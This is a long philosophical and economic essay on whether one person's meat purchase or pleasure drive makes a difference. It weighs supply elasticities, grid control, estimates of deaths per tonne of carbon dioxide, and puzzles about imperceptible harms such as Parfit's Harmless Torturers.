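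Other ranchers lease grazing land from the government. The number of permits is limited and doesn't depend on the price of beef, and holding a permit generally makes sense only if the rancher grazes as many cattle as it allows. So the same number of cattle will graze on that land unless the expected price changes a lot. Budolfson thinks chicken production is similarly insensitive, because profits there depend mostly on costs such as feed and fuel.

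McMullen and Halteman accept much of this description of individual farmers. In a competitive industry, they say, most producers absorb a small fall in price and carry on. Those who respond are already close to giving up, such as a rancher with a good offer from a property developer. A large industry nearly always has some producers in that position, and their departures reduce production over six months to a year. McMullen and Halteman also argue that the other influences on ranchers weaken Budolfson's argument. If feed prices keep changing, so does the beef price at which a rancher would quit, and a shopper has even less idea how close the current price is to that point.

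Grazing permits are a better example for Budolfson, because they could hold part of the national herd constant. But they would do so whether one person gave up beef or ten thousand people did, until the price fell far enough to make some permits not worth using. Permits are therefore a reason to expect beef production to respond weakly to demand in general, but not to think that one purchase has much less than its share of that response. McMullen and Halteman mention another policy that could weaken the response, a government promise to buy farmers' surplus at a fixed price. They say governments have largely abandoned such schemes, and that even these only delayed the effect of a fall in demand.

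### Why a constant surplus doesn't settle the matter

Over a long period, the number of chickens a shop orders must roughly equal the number it sells plus the number it discards. If it sells one fewer, it must either order one fewer or discard one more. To tell which, we need to know how the shop sets its orders, not just how much it usually wastes.

Isaacs and colleagues describe a grocer who always orders a thousand more chickens than he expects to sell. If his average sales fall by one, he will order one fewer. If a shop had a standing order for 100 chickens a week and its average sales fell from 92 to 91, it would throw away nine birds instead of eight, and the farm would receive the same order. A shop that orders 10% more than it expects to sell would cut its order by 1.1 birds for each sale it lost, so the buffer would make a purchase matter slightly more.

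McMullen and Halteman describe two kinds of buffer that real firms might have. An egg producer might fill a local warehouse and restock only when it is almost empty, which creates a large threshold of the sort Kagan described. The second kind is waste from imprecision that is too expensive to remove. For example, a company could track the age and location of every chicken, but the system might cost more than the birds it saved. This waste would be about the same whether sales were high or low. A shopper can't learn from either kind of buffer how close she is to a threshold.

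Budolfson's argument depends on firms behaving like the shop with the standing order, at least when sales change only a little. McMullen and Halteman think competition prevents this. Profit margins in farming and food retail are low, and a firm that sells unwanted chickens to a dog food company is only limiting its losses. A firm that let its waste grow whenever sales fell would be at a disadvantage to one that adjusted its orders.

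The evidence for this is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They cite general research on supply chains but don't analyse the orders of any shop or processor. They also acknowledge that food retailers waste a lot, partly because labour is expensive and each item is cheap. If a manager paid $30 an hour takes half an hour to revise an order, and each wasted chicken costs the shop $3, the revision is worth making only if it saves at least five chickens. Automatic ordering removes most of that labour cost in shops that use it.

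Low average margins don't show that many producers are close to quitting either. McMullen and Halteman cite a study in which the largest farms' unit costs were only 60% of those of smaller farms. If both kinds of farm survive in the same market, the large ones must have some room to absorb losses. But the smaller ones may survive by selling something different, such as organic or local meat, in which case the large farms could still be competing fiercely with one another. They also describe the big meat companies as an oligopoly, in which a few firms dominate the market. Such firms may be able to influence the price, unlike the small farmers in economics textbooks.

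A company can also have a good commercial reason to keep its output steady. Changing output may mean hiring or dismissing staff and buying or selling equipment, so a company that expects sales to recover would rather wait. A processor might therefore change its plans only when sales had moved well outside their normal range, and an ordinary purchase would then rarely trigger a change. Such a buffer is less likely in a shop that orders cases of ten. The shop's forecast changes every week, and its supplier probably chose the case size to suit hundreds of other shops as well, so there is no reason for the forecast to stay near the middle of a case. If buffers of the kind Budolfson describes exist, processors are more likely to have them than supermarkets.

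### Cheaper chicken for everybody else

Even if every firm passes the change on, production usually falls by less than the amount people stop buying. A vegetarian posted *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?* on the Effective Altruism Forum after a friend made an extreme version of this point. The friend said that if some people stop buying meat, the price will fall until others eat all the meat they gave up.

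How much others eat depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which production changes when the price changes by 1%. The demand elasticity is the same measure for purchases. It is negative because people buy less when the price rises, so the calculation uses its absolute value.

Suppose that people buy a million chickens a week, and then some of them stop, so that demand at the old price drops by 10,000 birds, or 1%. Let the supply elasticity be 1.5 and the absolute demand elasticity 0.7, and call the percentage fall in the price x. Producers cut output by 1.5x per cent, and the remaining customers buy 0.7x per cent more. The price stops falling when these two responses together account for the missing 1%:

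1.5x + 0.7x = 1

This gives a price fall of about 0.45%. Production falls by 1.5 times that, or 0.68%, which is about 6,800 chickens. Other customers eat the remaining 3,200. With any other elasticities the price falls by 1/(supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity) per cent, so for each chicken that goes unbought, production falls by:

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

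The friend would be right if the supply elasticity were zero, so that farms raised the same number of chickens at any price. With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and the same demand, production would fall by 0.22 of a chicken for each chicken not bought. With a supply elasticity of 10, it would fall by 0.93. The calculation assumes that people who give up chicken don't replace it with another animal product.

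### Estimates for different foods

The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk published estimates of this kind in their book *Compassion, by the Pound*. Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, reported the figures below from a draft and warned that the published chapters might differ. The chicken figure matches the one Isaacs, Lerner and Russell used to calculate the effect of a million purchases. The last column shows how much more responsive supply would have to be than demand for the formula to give each figure.

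| Food given up | Fall in total consumption | Supply elasticity divided by demand elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lb of milk | 0.56 lb | 1.3 |
| 1 lb of beef | 0.68 lb | 2.1 |
| 1 lb of pork | 0.74 lb | 2.8 |
| 1 lb of chicken | 0.76 lb | 3.2 |
| 1 egg | 0.91 egg | 10 |

Norwood and Lusk calculated these effects by combining separate estimates of how supply and demand respond to price. Nobody observed what happened when a person stopped buying eggs. They thought the supply of beef, and to a lesser extent milk, was probably unresponsive, and that the supply of pork, and probably of chicken and eggs, was more responsive. Their explanation, quoted in a comment on *Misapplied economics and overwrought estimates*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, is that farmers can't adjust beef or milk production quickly, because a calf is born about a year after a farmer breeds the cow and producing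 beef or milk takes much longer.

The *Misapplied economics* post argues that this explanation applies only to the short run. A chicken farmer who starts losing money will still sell the birds he has, and may finish raising the current flock. Later he can shrink the business or close it. The price then rises, and people who were eating extra chicken because it was cheap go back to other foods. If the cost of producing a chicken doesn't depend on the size of the industry, the price eventually returns to its old level and production falls by one chicken for each chicken not bought. If the cost per chicken falls as the industry grows, production falls by more than one chicken for each chicken not bought.

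Some commenters on the post replied that meat probably costs more to produce as the industry grows, because it uses a lot of land, water and feed, and a large, old industry will already have used the cheapest sources. In that case, buying one more unit of meat still raises long-run production by less than one unit. The post's author accepted this as a complete argument for treating meat that way, but was less confident of the conclusion.

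McMullen and Halteman also expect a long-run effect close to one, although they admit no accurate studies exist of long-run supply for particular meat industries. But part of their account suggests a lower figure. They say the first producers to leave are the least competitive and those with the best alternatives. The remaining producers would then accept a slightly lower price, so the price needn't return all the way to its old level.

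The uncertainty is large even without the dispute about the long run. The forum question reports that Animal Charity Evaluators put the effect for chicken between 0.06 and 0.7. The organisation later said that the report containing this estimate didn't meet its current standards. If someone gives up the 25 chickens they would otherwise eat in a year, an effect of 0.06 means 1.5 fewer birds a year and an effect of 0.76 means 19. If Hedden is right about how much a chicken's suffering matters, the purchases would be wrong even at the lowest figure.

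These estimates also treat each food separately, so they are too low for someone who gives up several animal products at once, according to an answer to the forum question. If only chicken gets cheaper, other people will eat more of it partly by eating less beef and pork. If all meat gets cheaper together, they have less reason to switch from one kind to another, so they replace less of what that person stopped eating. A fall in demand for chickens also reduces the number of hens that farms keep for breeding. McMullen and Halteman cite an estimate that 16% of laying hens produce eggs for hatcheries rather than for food.

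### Switching off a light

Budolfson's electricity parody relies on the claim that switching off the lights at home has almost no effect on generation. He thinks it only lowers the local voltage slightly, and that the change in the household's meter reading is lost to rounding when the company adds up its readings.

Power grids work differently. The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. When someone switches off a 10-watt lamp, the load on the generators falls slightly and they turn slightly faster, which raises the frequency of the alternating current. The local voltage also tends to rise. On a grid where a sudden drop of 1,000 megawatts in demand would raise the frequency by a tenth of a hertz, the lamp raises it by a billionth of a hertz, which is too little for any instrument to detect. But the control systems at power stations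 respond to the total imbalance between supply and demand, which includes the lamp, while meter readings are mainly used for billing.

Many of these control systems ignore small changes in frequency and respond only when a change passes a threshold. But demand fluctuates constantly, so the frequency keeps crossing these thresholds, and switching off the lamp slightly changes when it crosses them. The wires can't store the unused energy, so at first it speeds up the generators and goes to other appliances, some of which draw a little more power at a higher frequency. Once the controls return the frequency to normal, power stations produce less than they would have with the lamp on.

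Grid operators also keep spare generating capacity ready in case a large power station fails. This buffer is permanent, and generation still follows demand. The T-shirt seller's surplus is more like a windy night when there is too much power and operators are already turning wind turbines down. Switching off a lamp then saves no fuel, because the operators just turn the turbines down a little further.

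So most of the time, a household that uses less power reduces generation by roughly the same amount, and Budolfson's parody doesn't count against Norcross. But the electricity example doesn't help Norcross much with chicken either, because a shop can throw away an unsold bird without telling anyone, while a grid has no comparable way to discard unused power.

### From the whole market to one buyer

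Market data are most useful for large changes. Lusk and Norwood (2009), in *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism*, found that a sizeable shift away from meat would significantly reduce the price and production of corn, much of which is fed to animals. Data on averages can also help an individual compare purchases. McMullen and Halteman use them to answer the philosopher Ted Warfield, who points out that paying a phone bill also supports factory farms, because the phone company's employees buy chicken. They estimate that a $100 phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs. The highest plausible figure they could find was $3.45, so spending $100 on chicken would support the industry at least 28 times as much.

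No dataset could show the effect of one person's purchase, however, and applying the elasticity formula literally to one purchase gives an absurd result. Suppose a country raises 30 million cattle a year and sells them for $1,500 each, with a supply elasticity of 0.5 and an absolute demand elasticity of 0.7. If someone gives up a whole animal's worth of beef, the formula implies that the price of every animal falls by about four thousandths of a cent, but no bidder at a cattle auction would lower a bid by so little.

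The result is easier to understand as an average over possibilities. If prices move only in whole cents, the buyer has about a 1 in 240 chance of lowering the price by one cent. Given the supply elasticity, a one-cent fall would lead to 100 fewer cattle a year. Her expected effect is 100/240, or about 0.42 of an animal, which matches the formula.

Budolfson considers almost exactly this possibility. He argues that even if someone's purchases did change the price of cattle by a cent, production would change far too little to bring the expected effect near the average. But the elasticity that implies 100 fewer cattle for a one-cent fall in price also implies 100,000 fewer for a $10 fall. A $10 fall consists of a thousand one-cent steps, so those steps must reduce the herd by an average of 100 animals each. This seems strange because nearly all ranchers would ignore any particular step, but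 a few who were already close to selling up would quit at one step or another. The next one-cent step could still have no effect if no rancher was that close to quitting.

Economists can check the figure of 100,000 against records of prices and herds, but they have to infer the 100 and the 0.42. To do so, they must assume that the buyer has no special reason to think the current price is far from the points at which ranchers would quit, and that shops, wholesalers and processors pass on small changes about as often as the average response implies. A researcher with several years of these firms' order records could test the second assumption by checking whether a firm orders less, on average, after weeks in which its sales happened to be slightly lower.

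## How much harm one car journey does

A car's exhaust goes directly into the atmosphere, so much of the uncertainty about the effect of buying a chicken doesn't apply. There is no shop, wholesaler or farm in between that could cancel out the driver's carbon dioxide by throwing away some surplus. Philosophers still disagree about whether a little more carbon dioxide means a little more harm, a small chance of great harm, or neither.

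### The Sunday driver

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) imagines driving an SUV that uses a lot of petrol on a Sunday just for fun. He accepts that global warming is real and serious, and thinks an individual's real duty is to press governments to act. He also feels that the drive is wrong, but won't trust that feeling unless he can find a moral principle to support it.

He starts with the principle that it is wrong to harm others, but denies that the drive harms anyone. He compares it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood after torrential rain, and says the quart does not cause the flood. He contrasts this with joining five people who are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, when three would be enough. The person who joins does help to cause the death, because he intends it and because pushing cars off cliffs is unusual. The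 Sunday driver intends no harm, and driving is ordinary.

He thinks a principle against increasing other people's risk would forbid far too much, since nearly everything we do raises somebody's risk slightly. He also rejects the test "what if everybody did that?", because it isn't wrong for one person to remain childless, even though the human race would die out if everybody did. He thinks an appeal to virtue fails too, because one drive needn't show that the driver has a bad character. He concludes that no defensible principle obliges individuals to reduce their emissions. He allows that it may be morally better not to drive wastefully, and that people who refrain deserve praise, according to College of Charleston's *It's Not My Fault*, a set of lecture notes on the paper.

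Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, argue that there is no moral requirement to refrain from emitting "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gases solely for enjoyment. "Joyguzzling" is their word for joyriding in a gas guzzler. Their claim doesn't excuse unlimited emissions, and there may still be some moral reason to stay at home. They also respond to critics who had tried to calculate the harm of a single drive.

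The river comparison is a better objection to the claim that the driver causes global warming than to the claim that he makes it worse. A quart of water doesn't cause a flood, but it makes the flood very slightly bigger. Whether that matters depends on what a slightly bigger flood does to the people downstream.

### From the exhaust to the temperature

Burning two US gallons of petrol, or nearly eight litres, produces about 18 kg of carbon dioxide. An ordinary car can go about 50 miles on that, and an inefficient one perhaps 30. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. Warming rises almost in proportion to emissions over the range that matters, so 18 kg should add about 0.000000000000008 °C. Much of that warming will last for centuries.

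If the driver stays at home, the petrol she doesn't buy lowers the market price very slightly, and other people burn some of it, just as other customers ate some of the unbought chicken. If oil supply and demand responded equally to price, her decision would cut world emissions by 9 kg instead of 18 kg, and her expected effect would be half of the figures below. A binding legal cap on emissions could reduce her effect further.

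Garvey (2011), in *Climate Change and Causal Inefficacy*, doubts that we can reason about emissions as Singer reasons about chickens. A shopper can almost picture how falling sales would close a farm, but the link between a DVD player left on standby and a melting ice cap involves clouds, ice, winds and decades of other people's emissions. A supercomputer can take more than a month to run a climate model. Garvey thinks that the less we understand how our actions contribute, the less thresholds will motivate us. He may be right about motivation, but ignorance doesn't make the expected harm smaller. Drivers also don't know whether a climate threshold is near, unlike the buyers in Budolfson's strongest cases, who knew that none was.

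### Three estimates

The philosopher John Nolt published one of the first estimates in 2011. He calculated that an average American is responsible over a lifetime for about one two-billionth of the relevant emissions. If those emissions cause the suffering or death of four billion people over the next thousand years, the average American's share is two people. Nolt called his result of one or two people crude. Most of its uncertainty comes from the figure of four billion, an assumption about centuries that no one can forecast.

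Nolt's method divides the total harm to get an average effect. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong object that the effect of a group of acts needn't split into equal pieces that correspond to the individual acts.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, argued in *Climate Matters* (2012) that a typical lifetime of emissions in a rich country destroys more than six months of healthy human life in total. He means this as an expected harm, but doesn't claim anyone could identify the victims. In his 2019 paper "Against Denialism", he applied the same reasoning to single acts. Nefsky reports in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that Broome distinguishes sudden events such as typhoons from gradual processes such as sinking water tables, which make people work harder to get water. An extra emission may have a small chance of affecting a typhoon, and Broome thinks it makes the gradual processes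 very slightly worse.

The most useful estimate for a single journey is a marginal one. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, calculated how many more people would die by 2100 if someone emitted one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. He added a curve relating temperature to the death rate to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. He built the curve from the three studies, out of 100 he surveyed, that best met his criteria. For each year, he multiplied the extra warming from the tonne by the slope of the curve at that year's temperature and by the number of deaths expected that year without climate change. Adding up the years gave 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes.

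In the model, an extra tonne of emissions does more harm when the world is already warmer. Climate change causes about 100,000 extra deaths a year until warming passes 2 °C above pre-industrial levels, but more than four million a year at 4 °C. An extra million tonnes emitted in 2020 causes five deaths between 2046 and 2050, when warming is about 2 °C, and 40 between 2096 and 2100, when it is about 4 °C. A tonne emitted now does most of its damage late in the century, and how much depends on what everyone else emits in the meantime.

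### The journey worked out

If every 4,434 tonnes emitted causes one death, then 246,000 journeys emitting 18 kg each cause one expected death. The 4,434-tonne figure assumes 4.1 °C of warming by 2100. If the world follows the model's best policy and warms by 2.4 °C, it takes 9,318 tonnes to cause a death, so the expected harm of each journey falls by about half. Broome (2025) says in *Philosophy protects the climate* that we are on track for about three degrees, which is between the two scenarios.

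| Activity | Carbon dioxide | Expected deaths at 4.1 °C | Expected deaths at 2.4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pleasure drive | 18 kg | 1 in 246,000 | 1 in 518,000 |
| One long return flight | about 1 tonne | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 9,300 |
| A year's driving in an average American car | 4.6 tonnes | 1 in 960 | 1 in 2,000 |

The figure for a year's driving comes from Bressler's comparison of a million tonnes to the annual emissions of 216,000 American cars. The tonne for a flight is a round number for one economy passenger crossing the Atlantic and back, and it leaves out the warming effect of vapour trails. The true figure depends on the aircraft, the seat and how full the plane is. The tonne is also an average. Flying is more like buying a chicken than driving a car, because an empty seat saves little fuel on the day and most of a passenger's effect comes from the chance that the airline will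 eventually schedule fewer or smaller planes.

The uncertainty about deaths is larger than the difference between the two scenarios. With Bressler's high estimate for a 4.1 °C world, the drive causes one expected death per 82,000 journeys, while with his low estimate it prevents one per 325,000. The low estimate is negative presumably because warming also reduces deaths from cold. The estimates leave out flooding, hunger, war and infectious disease, so the central figure is probably too low, and the negative one doesn't show that driving might be good for people overall.

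The harm also depends on the year of emission. Bressler calculates that 1,276 tonnes, an average American's lifetime emissions, would cause 0.29 deaths. State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, warns that this doesn't mean each living American will kill 0.29 people, because the calculation assumes the whole amount is added in 2020. The figures in the table are also for emissions in 2020, so they are only approximate for a journey made today.

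Later work supports the general size of the estimate but doesn't test it independently. In *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions*, Baldassare, Lute and colleagues (2025) used a simplified climate model to predict the effect of 3,084 companies' pledges to cut emissions. A company that emits between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year would reduce warming by only about a hundred-millionth of a degree by keeping its pledge. But over 92% of all the companies would each prevent at least one death by 2100, and together they would prevent 4.4 million.

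Baldassare and colleagues don't give a rate of deaths per tonne, but one of their results implies a rough one. They find that companies emitting over 1,000 tonnes a year can save a life by cutting emissions by 1% a year. For a company emitting 1,000 tonnes, the cut grows by 10 tonnes each year from 2024 to 2049, which adds up to about 3,500 tonnes for each life saved. That is close to Bressler's figure, as expected, because they used a mortality curve adapted from his.

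The three philosophical and economic estimates look further apart when we apply them to the same drive. If each victim in Nolt's and Bressler's estimates loses 20 years of life, the drive takes away between two and a half and five hours of life on Nolt's estimate, about 43 minutes on Bressler's, and at least four minutes on Broome's. Much of the difference arises because Nolt includes all serious harm over a thousand years, while Bressler counts only temperature-related deaths up to 2100.

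### Does a smooth curve apply to 18 kilograms?

Bressler's calculation can't settle the philosophical dispute, because it assumes that deaths rise smoothly with temperature. Even if that holds for millions of tonnes, it might not hold for 18 kg. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that the harm emerges only from very large quantities of gas, so a tiny part of the gas needn't do a tiny part of the harm.

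But the argument Isaacs and colleagues made about a million chickens also applies to a million tonnes, or about 56 million steps of 18 kg. A driver with no idea which steps do the harm should assign her journey the average effect, one death per 246,000 journeys. The argument is easier to defend for emissions than for chickens, because no company arranges its business to keep the atmosphere away from thresholds.

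Nefsky reports Budolfson's objection that even if the journey pushes emissions over a threshold, the billions of other people who are also emitting would have crossed it a moment later without the journey. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong argue similarly. At Garvey's figure of 1,000 tonnes a second for the whole world, the delay would be 18 millionths of a second. It seems absurd that such a short delay could save anybody.

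Nefsky answers that emissions may one day peak. If the peak falls exactly at a threshold, the world would never have crossed that threshold without the journey. She regards this coincidence as highly unlikely, but Kagan's arithmetic still applies. If there is a threshold at every million tonnes and crossing each one kills 226 people, a driver who has no idea where the peak will fall has a 1 in 56 million chance of causing those deaths, and the expected harm is the same as before.

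Even a pure delay isn't negligible. In Bressler's hotter scenario, climate change kills 4.6 million people a year by the end of the century, or one about every seven seconds. If the world reaches that state 18 millionths of a second later, it spends that much less time there. Seven seconds is about 380,000 times as long as the delay, so the delay prevents roughly one expected death per 380,000 journeys avoided. This is only a rough check that uses the same smooth curve, but it shows that a delay too short to notice can still mean an expected harm close to Bressler's figure, because the harm being delayed is so large.

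### Storms that might have happened anyway

Broome also answers the timing objection by appealing to the butterfly effect. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a minute disturbance can grow until it changes the weather everywhere. A tiny fraction of a second's difference in when people emit carbon dioxide could therefore alter where a storm goes decades later, or whether it forms at all.

Nefsky objects that such a disturbance is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so the expected effects cancel out. Christopher Morgan-Knapp and Charles Goodman accept this about a walk in the park, which also disturbs the air, but think a drive is different because carbon dioxide traps heat, which makes bad outcomes slightly more likely than good ones. Nefsky replies that, except at the peak, a drive only changes very slightly when the carbon dioxide concentration reaches a given level, and that this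 shouldn't favour either outcome.

She is right that chaos by itself adds no expected harm, but it doesn't cancel the warming. If the drive brings the whole path of warming forward, even by 18 millionths of a second, the climate at each later date is very slightly hotter than it would have been. That slightly raises the odds of deadly heat, while chaos changes which storms and heatwaves occur.

If the butterfly effect works as Broome describes, the driver's excuse that her trip makes no difference is probably false. The trip may eventually cause disasters that kill hundreds of people and prevent others that would have killed hundreds. The same is true of staying at home, or of sneezing. Nobody can predict these effects, so in deciding whether to drive, she can take account only of the small average harm that remains.

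### Weighing the harm against the pleasure

One expected death per 246,000 drives may still be too little to make the drive wrong. The harm has to be weighed against how much more the driver enjoys the drive than the next best way to spend the afternoon. If she would enjoy a walk almost as much, the extra pleasure is small. Assuming each death takes away 20 years of life, the question is whether that extra pleasure justifies an expected loss of 43 minutes of a stranger's life.

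Economists would compare the drive's harm and benefit in money. Bressler estimates that the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide, including deaths, is $258 in the hotter scenario and $158 in the cooler one. At those rates the drive does between $2.84 and $4.64 of damage, which many drivers would pay for an enjoyable afternoon. But the estimate discounts future deaths and values them in proportion to the world's average consumption. If we treat a death in 2090 like a death today, and value preventing it at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the damage is about $41. For a driver who would pay $20 for the outing, the drive is worth taking on Bressler's valuation but not on this one.

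Car crashes in the United States kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles driven, or about one per 1.5 million drives of 50 miles. The central climate estimate is about six times that rate. Most people think the risk of a crash doesn't make a careful pleasure drive wrong, which gives some support to Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong. However, many people who die in crashes chose to travel by car, whereas most victims of climate change will have had no say in the drive and no benefit from it.

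### Ms Lavish and Ms Green

Nefsky thinks the expected-effect approach fails whatever the results of these calculations. She imagines Ms Lavish, who heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic highway on most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and gets around by bicycle and public transport. She occasionally drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods for a hike.

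Suppose Green drives farther than Lavish but in a more efficient car, so that one trip by either woman produces the same amount of carbon dioxide. Suppose also that each would get the same pleasure from her trip. The two trips then have the same expected harm and benefit. If the harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, none of Lavish's Sunday drives is wrong. If it is large enough, Green's rare drive to go hiking is wrong too. Nefsky finds both conclusions implausible.

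Defenders of the theory can't assume that Green benefits more because her outings are rare, since Lavish may enjoy her drive more as a weekly ritual, and Green may have good hikes closer to home. Assessing whole lifestyles doesn't help either if the theory also applies to single acts. Lavish's year of driving can have a bad expected result only if some of her drives do, and any of those could match one of Green's. Nefsky concludes that we should look for an obligation to keep emissions low enough over time, which Green meets and Lavish doesn't.

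The best reply is to accept that the two drives are equally wrong, or equally permissible, but deny that this makes the women morally alike. If the drives are wrong, Lavish does wrong every week and Green perhaps twice a year. Nefsky rejects this reply because she thinks Green does nothing wrong. But her own proposal also has an awkward result. Lavish's 50 Sunday drives emit 900 kg in total, and so do the drives of 50 people like Green who each go to the woods once. In either case, it would take about 4,900 such sets of drives to cause one expected death. On Nefsky's view, Lavish may be acting wrongly while all 50 of the others are blameless, although the people harmed by the warming are no better off in the second case.

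This doesn't refute Nefsky, because she isn't trying to rank drives by their results. But it means her example will mainly persuade people who already think that someone's past emissions can affect whether their next drive is permissible. A consequentialist has no reason to think so, unless the past emissions change the effect of the next 18 kg.

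## Effects too small for anyone to notice

The estimates for a single drive are of deaths, which either happen or don't. Pain, thirst and discomfort seem different because they can apparently increase by amounts too small for anyone to feel. If each person's act adds only such an amount, there may be no threshold to cross, and so no small chance of a large effect, which the expected-value argument depends on.

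### Beans, water and switches

In Glover's 1975 paper, 100 bandits rob a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 baked beans. If each bandit takes one plate, he has plainly taken somebody's lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, the villagers still lose all their food and each bandit still leaves with 100 beans, but no villager would notice the loss of the one bean that any single bandit took.

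Glover concludes that when harm builds up in amounts too small to detect, each person's contribution counts as a fraction of a detectable harm, not as zero. Pomona College's summary calls this his principle of divisibility. By this principle, each bandit has done as much harm as if he had taken one lunch. Glover contrasts such cases with elections, where the outcome changes at a precise threshold.

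In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) adapted Glover's case into one about helping, called the Drops of Water. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart that will go out to the men. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit assumes that the water relieves the men's thirst but doesn't affect their health. He accepts that a man could tell a thousandth of a pint from nothing, so he supposes that 100 people have already poured in their pints and that nobody would notice any further thousandth. The other 900 must decide whether to add theirs.

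In Parfit's best-known case, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims, who start each day in mild pain. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim's machine. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each machine still gets a thousand turns, so the victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers.

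### Three statements that can't all be true

Each of these seems right when applied to one of the victims:

1. No single turn of the switch makes his pain worse.
2. His pain after a thousand turns is much worse than before the first.
3. If his pain is no worse after one turn, and no worse again after the next, then it is no worse after both turns than it was before them.

The first statement implies that the pain after one turn is no worse than at the start, and that the pain after two turns is no worse than after one. The third statement then implies that the pain after two turns is no worse than at the start. Repeating this step up to the thousandth turn shows that the victim is no worse off at the end of the day, which contradicts the second statement. The second statement is part of the story and describes something machines could easily do, so either the first or the third must be false.

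Parfit rejects the claim that a pain cannot get worse unless the person notices. In his view, a pain is worse in the morally relevant sense if the person minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop. People make small mistakes when they report other experiences, and he sees no reason why they couldn't also fail to notice that they mind a pain slightly more. If he is right, each Harmless Torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, and the total is as large as the suffering each torturer used to inflict on one person.

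Parfit tests this view by imagining a day when only one torturer comes to work. Each victim already has a natural pain about as bad as 500 turns of the switch would cause. The torturer presses his button once, knowing that nobody will notice the difference. Parfit was inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. If they are right, the amount of pain each torturer adds can't explain why the thousand torturers act wrongly on an ordinary day, because the lone torturer adds just as much. Parfit therefore preferred to appeal to what the torturers do together.

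### "Are you in pain?"

Kagan accepts that some harms might go unnoticed, but he doesn't think that pain can get worse without feeling worse. A stronger current may make the victim's nerves fire faster, but in Kagan's view that doesn't matter morally if the victim feels the same. He also rejects solutions that give each person a share of the total harm. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, equal shares would credit each person with five lives. The fifth person could then justify joining the other four instead of saving someone else who would otherwise die. This objection is weaker in the case of Glover's bandits, because every bean a bandit takes leaves a villager with less food.

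Kagan solves the problem by denying that every step could be unnoticeable. He imagines one victim and a thousand people, each of whom controls one switch. With no switches on, the victim answers "no" when someone asks if he is in pain. If no single switch makes a noticeable difference, he must still answer "no" with one switch on, then with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand switches on he is in agony and answers "yes". So his answer must change somewhere, and at least one switch must make a noticeable difference. Kagan thinks this follows from the meaning of the words, so no experiment is needed.

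The victim's answer can change gradually, without a sudden jump from "no" to "yes". He might first deny being in pain a little less confidently, and later mention mild discomfort. He might also be unable to tell 66 switches from 67 when he compares them directly, although 67 feels different from none and 66 doesn't. Kagan counts that as a noticeable difference too. If Kagan is right, torture by many small steps is another threshold case. No torturer knows whether his switch will make a noticeable difference, so each must take account of the chance that it will.

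### The paradox of the heap

Nefsky answered Kagan in 2011. As Barnett explains in *No Free Lunch* (2018), Nefsky thinks Kagan's argument fails whether it relies on the victim's pain or on what the victim says about it.

The version about pain resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to create one, so it seems that no amount of sand could be a heap. Philosophers agree that this conclusion is false but disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Many think that "heap" has no sharp boundary, so no particular grain makes the heap. Nefsky says that Kagan treats an argument of this kind as a simple proof that vague boundaries can't exist. If the boundary between being in pain and not being in pain is vague, a thousand steps might together make a large difference to how the victim feels, even though no single step changes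 how he feels.

Kagan anticipated part of this. He says his argument doesn't solve the puzzle about heaps, because a grain can make a pile look slightly different without turning it into a heap. But someone who thinks feelings have vague boundaries can reply that "feels slightly different" is vague in the same way as "heap".

The version based on what the victim says avoids vagueness, because his words must change at some definite point. Nefsky asks why we should treat these reports as perfect indicators of his sensations. Suppose he has the same borderline feeling with 212 switches on as with 213, and could equally call it tingling or mild pain. If he must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether he is in pain, he may say "no" at 212 and "yes" at 213.

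### Asking many times

An arbitrary answer matters less if the question is asked repeatedly. Kagan suggests that one more switch might make the victim report discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. He credits the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy with a similar idea. Their 1997 paper, "Self Torture and Group Beneficence", discusses Warren Quinn's story of a man who accepts money to turn up the current in a device attached to his body, one tiny step at a time. On their statistical approach, two settings are indistinguishable only if the person would give each possible answer equally often at both, so failing to tell them apart once is not enough.

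By that test, the thousand switches can't all be unnoticeable. If the victim says "yes" 0% of the time at the start and 100% of the time at the end, each switch raises the rate by an average of a tenth of a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 10% from one of 11% at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need nearly 15,000 answers at each setting. To tell 50% from 50.1%, she would need about four million at each. So it isn't surprising that the victim notices nothing when he compares two settings once.

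The statistics don't fully answer Nefsky, because a switch could make the victim readier to say "yes" without changing what he feels. Gunnemyr also finds problems with two variants of Kagan's argument in *Making a vague difference* (2024). One assumes that someone who can't perceive a difference between A and B, or between B and C, can't perceive one between A and C. The other assumes that triangulation (comparison with some third state) is always possible.

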